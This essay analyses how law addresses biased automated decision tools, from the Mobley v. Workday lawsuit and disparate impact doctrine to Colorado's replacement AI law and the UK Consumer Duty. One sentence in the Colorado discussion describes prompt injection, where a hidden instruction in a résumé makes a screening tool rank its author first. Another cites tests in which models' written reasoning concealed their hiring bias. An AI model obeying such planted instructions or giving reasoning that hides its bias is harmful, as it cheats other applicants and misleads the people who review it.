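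The test for age claims is easier for employers to meet. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and there is no third step. The same tool could therefore be lawful with respect to age but not race. This matters in *Mobley* because the claim that has advanced furthest is about age.

### From the complaint to the 2026 rulings

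Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He said that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its screening tools and had got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. He says the requirements for another, at Hewlett Packard, matched the contract work he was already doing there. He alleges that the tools were trained on biased data, and that personality tests sold under Workday's name mark down people with conditions like his.

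The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him try again. According to the law firm Proskauer, his second complaint added the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. Judge Rita Lin accepted that theory in July, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She reasoned from the statutes, which define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. On her reading, an outside company to which employers hand a traditional hiring function, such as rejecting applicants, can itself be liable, whether it uses people or software.

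The judge contrasted this with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate and discards everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet program is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical case where a vendor knows that its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, but the employers using it don't. The lawyer agreed that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer could succeed only if the employer knew. Without agent liability, then, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that case.

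In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective, meaning a joint lawsuit that people aged 40 and over can choose to enter. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) limits it to applicants whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them, where the employer received that result or the software rejected them automatically. They need not have been qualified for the job, because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. (Qualifications could still affect who gets damages.)

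The judge applied a low standard, requiring only substantial allegations that a single policy affected all the plaintiffs. The ruling's immediate effect was to let their lawyers notify other applicants. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. The judge replied that widespread alleged discrimination is no reason to withhold notice. More than 15,000 people have joined the case.

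In March 2026, the judge held that the age discrimination law lets job applicants, as well as employees, bring disparate impact claims (HR Dive, 2026). Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that applicants cannot bring such claims. Workday asked for permission to appeal before the case ended. The judge refused in July, saying an appeal would not "materially advance" the end of the case (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026). A later appeal could still remove the age claim.

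In June the judge allowed claims under California's civil rights law, including those of applicants who live outside California, because the plaintiffs say Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood point out in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday's liability under that law depends on its own conduct, so the applicants do not first have to prove a case against each of its customers.

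### What the applicants have yet to prove

All of these rulings took the applicants' allegations as a starting point. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to turn the case into a class action, which could cover people who had never signed up. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) summarises their claims. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age collective, in filings described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The two sides disagree about nearly every fact that matters:

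| Question | The applicants | Workday |
|---|---|---|
| Did its AI assess these people? | It scored, sorted, ranked or screened them | There is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of those who joined |
| Who rejected them? | Employers delegated screening to the tools | Recruiters and managers at each employer |
| Is there a single practice to judge? | One recommendation system | Three features built by two companies, which each customer configures |
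| Where did any bias come from? | Training on employers' existing workforces | It disputes this and says the tools look only at job qualifications |

Mobley's rejections were enough to get the case past a motion to dismiss, but they are weak evidence of discrimination on their own. The plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's software handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who applied for 100 jobs would be rejected every time, even without any bias. That would be a lot of people on a platform this size, and people who keep getting rejected also keep applying.

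Comparing success rates between groups would be much stronger evidence. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not do this for age because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include ages. It also says the expert gave no opinion on what caused any disparity.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If the AI were responsible, Workday argues, the second group should have treated them better. This is a fair argument against the idea that the software rejected everyone automatically, but a weak one against a subtler bias. More than nine in ten applications fail anyway, so a tool could noticeably worsen older applicants' chances while most of them saw the same string of rejections.

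Lawsuits depend partly on the lawyers who bring them. In January 2026, the judge said there was evidence that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel," according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A regulator running an annual test does not depend on plaintiffs' lawyers in the same way.

### What the case means for employers

An employer can still be liable when applicants can sue the vendor, even if the employer did not build the model and cannot retrain it. The 2024 order relies on an earlier Supreme Court statement that an employer cannot avoid its responsibilities by delegating a discriminatory programme to someone else. Employment Law Worldview's *When Artificial Intelligence Discriminates* notes other lawsuits against employers themselves.

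An employer may be the only party liable for its own settings. In *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, Strydom (2026) draws this lesson from the spreadsheet example. If an employer tells the software to reject anyone without a recent degree and older applicants lose out, the vendor is unlikely to share the blame, because the employer chose that criterion. If the vendor's AI ranks those applicants low for reasons the employer never chose, both may be liable. Employers that keep no record of which features they switched on, and why, will struggle to show which of these happened.

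The fight over evidence in *Mobley* complicates the idea that a vendor with thousands of customers ought to be in the best position to notice a pattern no single employer could see. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday had a legal right to demand it from them. Some of the customers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Strydom recounts that in July the court also held that Workday does not possess the data, although it is stored on Workday's servers. The data is in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts bar it from freely accessing.

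Workday has tested at least one of the tools for bias. The magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protects those tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The ruling gives vendors some reassurance that testing for bias will not automatically create evidence against them. It also lets a vendor advertise its testing while withholding the results from the people best placed to challenge them. An employer that has to defend its own use of the tool may not see the results either.

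Unlike the sulphur dioxide programme, the case has a measurement problem. Results exist for hundreds of millions of applications, but nobody has yet combined the scores, the outcomes and the applicants' ages or races in a form that a court can use.

### Settlements over biased tools

Other claims about automated screening have ended in payments without a court ruling on whether the tool was unlawful. SafeRent sells scores that landlords use to screen tenants. Renters in Massachusetts alleged that its score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants who had housing vouchers, because it relied on their credit history and ignored the voucher, which would pay much of the rent. In 2024 SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million and agreed that for five years it would not score voucher holders unless outside experts had validated the score.

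In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with the Massachusetts attorney general. The state alleged that Earnest's lending model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which counted against Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had not tested the model for such effects. Earnest agreed to test its models and adopt written controls.

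In both cases an unequal result triggered the claim, but the settlement then set rules for the company's conduct. SafeRent accepted something close to a prescriptive rule and Earnest a management-based one. Liability for results can lead to detailed rules for one company without a legislature having to write them for everyone, but competitors can only guess how far the same terms would apply to them.

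In a third settlement, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to resolve a federal claim that it had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over.

### The case against liability for results

Critics say that the doctrine pushes companies towards quotas. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that disparate impact violates the guarantee of equal treatment because it requires companies to rebalance results by race. The delivery company, for example, could need a costly study to prove that its penalty for time out of work is necessary. It would be cheaper to pass another 150 women without examining the penalty.

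This shortcut is itself illegal, which partly answers the objection. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates did much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against those who passed, because it lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. Title VII also says that employers need not give preferences to correct an imbalance, and an employer can keep a justified practice even if it produces a gap.

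So the law does not require quotas, but it still leaves companies some incentive to use them. A company may quietly adjust its numbers if it thinks a lawsuit over a visible gap is more likely than one over a hidden preference. It can avoid this dilemma by looking for a better tool before using one on applicants. For example, removing a needless penalty for career breaks helps women without treating any applicant differently because of sex.

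A second complaint is that companies are held liable for differences they did not create. Schools, past employers and family responsibilities all affect who has the qualifications for a job. The first step of the test partly addresses this by requiring the applicant to tie the disparity to a particular practice. If a hospital needs licensed nurses and few men hold a licence, the relevant comparison is among licensed applicants, not all men and women. The second step allows necessary criteria even when groups differ on them for historical reasons. The company still has to pay to prove that a criterion is necessary, which a large employer can afford more easily than a small one.

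The complaint about uncertainty is harder to answer. The four-fifths guideline does not decide a case, and the statute gives no figure for how necessary a practice must be or how much worse an alternative may perform. If a new version of the delivery company's tool raised the women's pass rate from 24% to 35%, but the share of new drivers who quit within a year rose from 10% to 11%, a judge could reasonably rule either way on whether the two versions were equally effective.

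The standard of reasonable care in negligence cases is similarly vague, but a company can at least copy its competitors' precautions. Disparities, however, depend on the company's own applicants and may change with each software update. The present rule is vague partly because it allows justified differences. A fixed threshold would remove the uncertainty, but it would also make the quota objection much stronger, because meeting the threshold would then be a complete defence.

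### The federal retreat and the states

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, an executive order that aims to end disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order calls such liability unlawful and tells all federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* argues that the order rests on a misunderstanding of the law, and says it pushed agencies to drop pending cases and to ask courts to lift earlier judgments won on disparate impact claims.

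The order's constitutional argument goes further than the Supreme Court has. In 2015 the court upheld disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, while warning judges not to apply them in ways that would force companies to use quotas. A president also cannot repeal a statute. Title VII still contains the three steps, so private plaintiffs like Mobley can continue to sue.

Applicants who sue over unequal results now get little federal help. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, supported Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the EEOC cited its own guidance on AI hiring tools, which it has since deleted. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact.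 The people who had complained could still sue, but at their own expense and without the agency's power to demand records. In cases of software bias, losing the agency's investigations may hurt applicants more than losing its legal arguments, because each applicant sees only their own rejection.

Federal agencies have also retreated from disparate impact outside employment. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to rewrite its lending rules, arguing that the federal law on equal credit does not cover disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil rights rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Supreme Court had barred private lawsuits under rules of that kind in 2001, which left federal agencies as the main enforcers, so the Justice Department's change leaves a larger gap in enforcement than the retreat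 in employment does.

Some states have moved the other way. California's employment rules on automated systems, in effect since October 2025, make an employer's anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, whatever the employer intended. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules that cover automated tools. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

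These laws may face a federal challenge. According to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*, the 2025 order also directs the attorney general to determine whether federal authority overrides state rules on disparate impact. For now, an employer that hires nationwide has to meet the stricter states' standards regardless of what the federal government enforces.

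### Texas and the requirement of intent

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, instead forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the act, a disparate impact alone is not enough to show that intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and a company has 60 days to fix a violation before the state can seek a penalty.

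This rule avoids the main objections to liability for results. A company that has no wish to discriminate can know that it is complying without statistical analysis, and it gains nothing by adjusting its numbers. The rule also fits the common view that intent is what makes discrimination wrong. However, it excludes unintended bias almost by definition.

*Mobley* shows how much an intent standard can leave out. In the same 2024 order, the judge dismissed the intentional discrimination claims and let the disparate impact claims proceed. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about its tools' discriminatory effects, but the District Court, following an appeals court, ruled that awareness of the consequences alone is not intent. If Texas courts read the Texas act the same way, an employer could measure an impact ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool to save money without violating the act. The state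 would need evidence that the employer kept the tool because of the gap rather than despite it.

An employer that never measures anything is even safer. Disparate impact law gives companies some reason to check for bias, because they may have to justify any disparity an applicant's expert later finds. The Texas act offers a defence to companies that discover a violation through their own testing, but unintended bias is not a violation, so the defence gives them little reason to test for it.

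Companies in Texas can still be liable for disparate impact in employment, since Title VII applies there and the state's employment code has a similar provision. The gap is wider in lending, where the federal government is withdrawing disparate impact liability and state law may not replace it. The Texas act could apply to a company that programmed an age limit into its software, as iTutorGroup allegedly did. A lender whose model penalised Black applicants by using their colleges' default rates would violate the act only if someone could prove that the lender intended that result.

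## Colorado's AI Act and the law that replaced it

In 2024 Colorado passed a law that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in hiring, lending, housing, health care and other important decisions. The legislature replaced it before it took effect. Starting in January 2027, the new law will require companies to explain an automated decision to the person it hurts and, in some cases, to have a human reconsider it. It won't require them to check whether such decisions hurt one group more than others.

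### The 2024 act

Senate Bill 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act, covered AI systems that made a "consequential decision" about a person or were a substantial factor in one. It defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact, so it covered unintentional discrimination too. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from any known or reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination.

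The act then listed more specific duties, and it is easier to see what happened to them if they are sorted by type:

| Part of the 2024 act | Type of rule | In the 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Close to negligence, but with no need for harm | Removed |
| Deployer's risk management programme | Management-based | Removed |
| Deployer's yearly impact assessment | Management-based | Removed |
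| Report to the attorney general within 90 days of finding discrimination | Disclosure triggered by a result | Removed |
| Developer's documentation for deployers | Prescriptive | Kept in a narrower form |
| Notice, explanation, correction and appeal for individuals | Prescriptive | Kept with changes |

The duty of care came closest to an outcome-based rule, because it specified a result to avoid and left the means open. But it set no maximum gap between groups, and liability depended on a company's precautions. A company that carried out the act's specific duties would also have been presumed to have used reasonable care, unless the attorney general rebutted that presumption. Most companies would therefore have treated the act as a management-based rule and kept records of their compliance.

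The file might still have been useful. The act would have required most employers to review each system every year to ensure that it was not causing discrimination. A competent review would have found the gap at the employer whose screening tool passed 30% of men and 18% of women. That employer would then have had to justify the gap, fix it or report it, whereas New York City only requires an employer to publish it.

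### How it fell before taking effect

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 despite stating reservations about it. Attempts to amend it failed in both the regular and the special legislative sessions of 2025, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group. The special session did postpone the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Polis also convened a working group on the act, and FPF, a privacy think tank, notes that the replacement includes several of the group's recommendations.

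In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act, arguing that parts of it violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. The US Justice Department moved to join the case, and a federal order that month suspended enforcement. Legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the Senate first passed the bill by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6. Polis signed it on 14 May.

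The lawsuit probably added urgency, but Polis had wanted changes from the start. The replacement removed much of what xAI was challenging, particularly the duties about algorithmic discrimination, and EPIC thought this might leave the court with little or nothing to decide. The case was nonetheless continuing on 8 October, with enforcement still suspended (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). It isn't clear whether the suspension will affect the new law when it starts.

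Federal criticism continued after the repeal. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a July proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination two months after the state had repealed it.

### What the new law requires

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning software that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or recommendation, that helps someone make a decision about an individual. Its duties apply when the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, which is one about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services. To meet this test, the output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or by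 narrowing the options.

A deployer will have to do the following:

1. Before using the tool, give people clear notice of it. A prominent public notice, such as a link on the application page, is enough.
2. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, send the person a plain description of the decision and the tool's role in it. The message must also explain the person's rights and how to find out the tool's name, version, developer and sources of personal data. An adverse outcome includes a refusal, a cut in a service, and terms so much worse than other people's that they limit access.
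3. On request, tell the person how to obtain and correct inaccurate personal data.
4. On request, offer "meaningful human review" and reconsideration, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, must look at the underlying evidence and must not simply defer to the tool.
5. Keep the records needed to demonstrate compliance for at least three years after the decision.

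Developers must give deployers a description of the tool's intended uses, the categories of data used to train it, its known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. They must also tell deployers about significant updates. These duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured or licensed the tool for consequential decisions. If an employer violates the developer's terms of use by asking a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, the employer probably still owes the applicants an explanation, but the developer doesn't have to help the employer write it.

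The law excludes some tools that could introduce bias, including software that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. A language model that condenses résumés for a recruiter may therefore be exempt, even if it describes men and women with the kinds of differences in wording that skewed salary estimates in Keita and colleagues' tests.

Other exclusions depend on the industry. Insurers covered by Colorado's separate insurance rules are treated as complying with the law in their insurance business, although the state has never adopted the bias test planned under those rules. Health providers and insurers covered by the federal medical privacy law are also mostly exempt, except as employers. A Colorado hospital using the biased care-management program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would only have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced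 technologies. The law has no minimum size for the companies it does cover, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that it also applies to nonprofits.

### What an explanation would contain

The 2024 act required a deployer to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The new act requires a description of the decision and the tool's role but does not mention reasons. It instead directs the attorney general, Phil Weiser, to adopt rules on the details by 1 January 2027.

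His first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), appeared in August and restored the requirement to give reasons. A company would have to name specific factors, such as a credit score and length of employment, and identify any inferences it had drawn from the person's data. Citing its "internal standards" would not be enough. In one example, a landlord who requires a deposit of two months' rent instead of one would have to disclose that the tenant received a risk score of 82 out of 100 for likely property damage, based on rental history and credit score.

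Under the same draft, a deployer is in breach if it cannot accurately explain how the tool influenced the decision. This could be the strictest requirement in the scheme, because it would discourage companies from using models they don't understand. Asking a language model for its reasons would not be a safe way to comply, because in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, the models' written reasoning gave no sign of their bias.

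The statute requires developers to disclose only "known" limitations, so a developer that never tests for bias has less to report. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law asks whether developers should have to disclose any tests they ran, how they ran them and what they found, or else state that they ran none. Such a rule would not require testing, but it would let buyers choose a vendor that had done some.

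### The dispute over "materially influence"

The notice also offered two standards for deciding whether a tool's output is too minor to count. Under Standard 1, the output is minor only if its effect on the decision is trifling or incidental. Under Standard 2, it is minor if it is not a "substantial factor", which may be the case when other, independent information played a significantly larger role. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, expects the choice between these standards to determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools.

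Suppose a tool scores an applicant 40 out of 100, and a recruiter sees the score, reads the résumé and rejects the applicant. Both standards presume that the score materially influenced the decision, because the recruiter saw it and the rejection was consistent with it. Under Standard 1, the employer could rebut this by showing, for instance, that the recruiter had recorded a judgment before seeing the score. Under Standard 2, the employer could show that a knowledgeable recruiter with authority to decide had independently reviewed substantial other information, which supported the rejection. If the rebuttal succeeds, the applicant has no right to an explanation or a review.

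The revised draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed that choice but wanted the department to drop the part of the presumption that relies on the decision matching the tool's output. He argued that a match does not establish causation, because a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the tool on independent grounds.

Agreement between a recruiter and a tool is weak evidence that the tool influenced the recruiter. If each rejects 80% of applicants independently, they will still agree 68% of the time. But the presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and only the employer knows how the recruiter reached the decision. New York City's law has no such presumption, which is partly why outsiders there cannot tell who is breaking it.

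Standard 2 also relies heavily on human reviewers, whose judgment may be influenced by the tool even when they consult information independent of it. The doctors in the hospital study had medical training, the authority to decide and access to their patients' records, yet they corrected little of the algorithm's bias. Colorado's health care exemption means the rules would not apply to those doctors, but a bank or an employer could use the same kind of review to avoid the law.

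### Other objections and where the rules stand

The Chamber's other objections are mostly about the burden on companies. According to Crenshaw, the October draft would require deployers to name each source of personal data, including their vendors' sources, and to give people the final score or ranking a tool assigned them. Crenshaw argues that companies with many vendors can't trace every source, and that disclosing scores could help competitors or fraudsters learn how a model works. The concern about disclosing scores has some merit for fraud detection, which the act already largely excludes, but less for hiring.

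SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the securities industry, asked the department to let businesses refuse human review of some high-volume decisions, such as rejected job and credit card applications, if the explanation includes the criteria that led to the rejection. Reviewing thousands of applications by hand is expensive, and "commercially reasonable" presumably allows businesses to refuse some reviews. But a general exception for high-volume decisions would deny review to many of the people the right was written for.

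At the public hearing on 26 October, business groups complained about the short time left to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months after the final rules. The department has said only that it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", and that statement isn't binding. EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility for harm, according to EPIC. The attorney general does not appear to have issued final rules yet, and the act takes effect on 1 January.

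### Enforcement and the division of fault

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. A breach counts as a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer protection law, which allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix the breach, he must send it a notice and wait 60 days before taking action. This requirement doesn't apply to knowing or repeated violations, and it expires in 2030. A company that failed to send an explanation may be able to fix the breach by sending it late.

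The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the act's first budget year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of one full-time employee, who would cover every sector in the act. The department, like New York City's, will probably depend on complaints, although Coloradans will at least learn by letter that a tool was involved.

People who believe a tool discriminated against them can still sue under existing law, including on the disparate impact theory in *Mobley*, and compliance with the new act is no defence. The act adds rules for discrimination claims under state law:

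- Both a developer and a deployer can be liable, and the court divides fault between them according to their relative responsibility.
- A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as the developer intended, advertised or agreed, and only if the tool materially influenced the decision.
- A contract cannot shift the cost of one party's own discrimination to the other, except that a developer that met its documentation duties may still be protected against uses it never intended. Either party can buy insurance.

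The first rule appears to settle whether a vendor can be a defendant under Colorado's own discrimination law. Mobley had to file two complaints before a judge allowed a claim against a vendor to proceed. The ban on shifting costs matters because a large vendor could otherwise use its contracts to make customers pay for its mistakes. With the ban, each party keeps a financial reason to prevent the part of the harm that it controls.

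Colorado's rule of dividing fault is fairer to deployers, but it also shifts the risk that a vendor can't pay onto the victim. Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the vendor 70% responsible and the employer 30%, but the vendor is bankrupt. The employer owes $30,000, and the applicant loses the other $70,000 unless another law makes the two jointly liable. In New Zealand's leaky-home cases, by contrast, councils paid the shares of builders who had disappeared.

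### Explaining bad outcomes and preventing unequal ones

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as a shift in focus from the technology itself to the real-world outcomes of AI systems. EPIC emphasises the loss of the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general.

The first reading is partly right, since the new law's most demanding duties begin when a person receives an adverse outcome. But the old law also depended on how companies used a system, and only the old law specified a result to avoid. Under the new law, an adverse outcome triggers a procedure, and a deployer complies by sending the explanation and handling any requests properly, whatever its selection rates are.

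The employer with the biased screener rejects 420 of 600 men and 328 of 400 women, so it may have to send 748 explanations. It doesn't have to mention the gap between men's and women's pass rates in any of them. The explanations would also cost the same if it rejected men and women at equal rates, so the expense gives it no particular reason to close the gap. To reduce the expense, it might instead reject fewer people or try to show that the tool did not materially influence its decisions.

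Human review would help some of these applicants without changing the pattern much. If a tenth of the rejected applicants ask for a review and half of those succeed, about 21 more men and 16 more women go through, and the impact ratio rises from 0.60 to about 0.66. Correcting personal data would do even less, because the data may be accurate. Amazon's program penalised women for accurate details in their résumés, and the act does not let people correct predictions or scores.

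These rights are much better suited to individual mistakes. A tenant whom a screening tool has confused with someone else can find out, correct the record and ask for a new decision. An outcome-based rule about average results would not guarantee this, because a company could meet any impact ratio and still make such errors. But the new law addresses a different problem from algorithmic bias.

The explanations could also make it easier to sue over unequal results. Mobley had to infer from the timing of a rejection that software was involved, while a rejected applicant in Colorado will be able to learn the product's name, version and developer. If the final rules also give people their scores, applicants could compare them by age or sex without the employer's database. The scores would come only from rejected people who asked for them, which is a poor sample for estimating a gap, but they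 might persuade a lawyer to seek the full records.

EPIC is right that the removed duties mattered, especially the yearly review, which would have made deployers look for patterns of discrimination that no individual explanation reveals. It is less clear how well those duties would have worked. New York City's experience suggests that companies find ways around a requirement to measure bias, and Colorado's assessments would normally have stayed in the company's files. The yearly review and the duty to report discrimination would have improved on an audit alone, but only if companies looked honestly and the attorney general had the staff to follow up.

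Neither law did much to address prompt injection. If one applicant hides an instruction in a résumé that makes a screening tool rank that applicant first, the others may get accurate explanations of their own scores but never learn that the hidden instruction put someone ahead of them.

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they require businesses to offer people either an opt-out from an automated decision or an appeal to a human. The rules waive this requirement for a tool used solely to assess applicants' ability to do a job, provided that the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Colorado could have borrowed this condition, which gives employers that want to avoid the cost of opt-outs and appeals a reason to test their tools' results.

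## The UK Consumer Duty: a duty to deliver good outcomes

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how banks, insurers and lenders treat their customers. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to check how their customers are faring and act if they are faring badly. This goes further than Colorado's new law, which governs what a company must tell people after a decision goes against them. The Duty came into force in July 2023, and a year later for products no longer on sale. The FCA did not write it with AI in mind but now relies on it instead of making AI rules.

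### What the Duty requires

The central rule is that a firm must "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Three general rules support it, which Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes new webpage about the Consumer Duty* (2026) summarises. A firm must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The FCA also names four outcomes that it expects:

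- Products and services: the product meets the needs of the customers it is meant for.
- Price and value: the price is reasonable for what the customer gets.
- Consumer understanding: customers get information they can use to make a decision in time.
- Consumer support: customers can get help, complain, switch or leave without needless obstacles.

A firm must regularly monitor the results its customers get, including whether one group does worse than another with the same product. If it finds a poor result, it must identify the cause and deal with it. If its own acts or omissions have caused foreseeable harm, it must put that right, with compensation where appropriate. The board has to review the results at least once a year.

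Under the Duty, the FCA judges a firm by what a prudent firm would reasonably have done, so a bad outcome is not in itself a breach. No rule sets a maximum gap in outcomes between groups. The standard resembles negligence, except that the FCA can act before anyone is hurt. The monitoring and board review requirements are management-based. But a British lender that measures a bad outcome can't just publish it and carry on, as a New York employer can. The lender's intent is also irrelevant, whereas it matters under the Texas act.

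The FCA can fine a firm any amount it considers appropriate, order compensation or restrict the firm's business. When it introduced the Duty, it decided not to let customers sue over a breach. They can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free to use and can order the firm to pay.

### Senior managers' personal accountability

A separate set of rules, the Senior Managers Regime, makes named people answer for each main part of a firm. The FCA approves them, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. The FCA can fine or ban a manager if the firm breaks a rule in their area and the FCA shows that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

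An IT failure at the bank TSB suggests what this could mean for AI. In 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that a supplier had built, and many of them could not use their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not making sure that the bank properly checked whether the supplier was ready. A manager who accepts an AI vendor's assurance that its model is fair, or hard to hijack, without checking it takes a similar risk.

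In January 2026, the FCA launched a review of AI in retail finance, led by Sheldon Mills, who had helped build the Duty. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) argues that personal accountability would be especially useful in a race to adopt AI, when a company might treat fines as a cost of growing fast.

### How the FCA applies the Duty to AI

The FCA says it has no plans for extra AI regulations, because existing frameworks deal with many of the risks and detailed rules would give firms less room to adapt. Instead, it supervises firms under the Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, explains how those rules apply, and helps firms test AI systems.

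Mills found the approach sound but expects it to come under strain as AI systems act with less supervision. The review sorts uses of AI by the role left to a person:

| Person's role | Example of what the AI does | How well the Duty works |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Summarises a product's terms | Well |
| Collaborator | Compares savings accounts with the user's input | Well |
| Consultant | Draws up a plan for switching accounts and asks for preferences | Well, though personalised offers raise questions about fair value |
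| Approver | Prepares a transfer for the user to authorise | Understanding and consent become harder to show |
| Observer | Carries out approved actions while the user monitors | Results are hard to evidence, and consent given once may not be enough |

In the last row, the AI may make thousands of small decisions, and a customer may lose money before noticing anything. Mills also warns that models may repeat historical bias, which would make it harder for firms to ensure fair results across customer groups.

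In October 2026, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision and testing. O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026) highlights the collection's warning about depending too heavily on AI suppliers. A month later, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to O'Hanlon's *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (2026), the FCA tells firms in this document to communicate transparently with customers.

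### A lending model that overcharges newcomers

Suppose a bank uses a model to set the interest rate on one-year loans of £5,000. Of its 10,000 borrowers, 1,000 moved to Britain in the past three years. They pay 16% on average and everyone else pays 11%. The model treats a short British credit history as a sign of risk. But the default rate is 4% in both groups.

The average rate across all borrowers is 11.5%, which looks unremarkable, so the bank will find the problem only if it splits the figures by group. The Duty does not prescribe a method for doing this. Here it is easy because the bank has each borrower's address history. If the worse-served group were an ethnic minority, the bank would probably have to survey its customers or estimate their ethnicity from names and addresses, which would introduce the same errors as Colorado's draft test would have.

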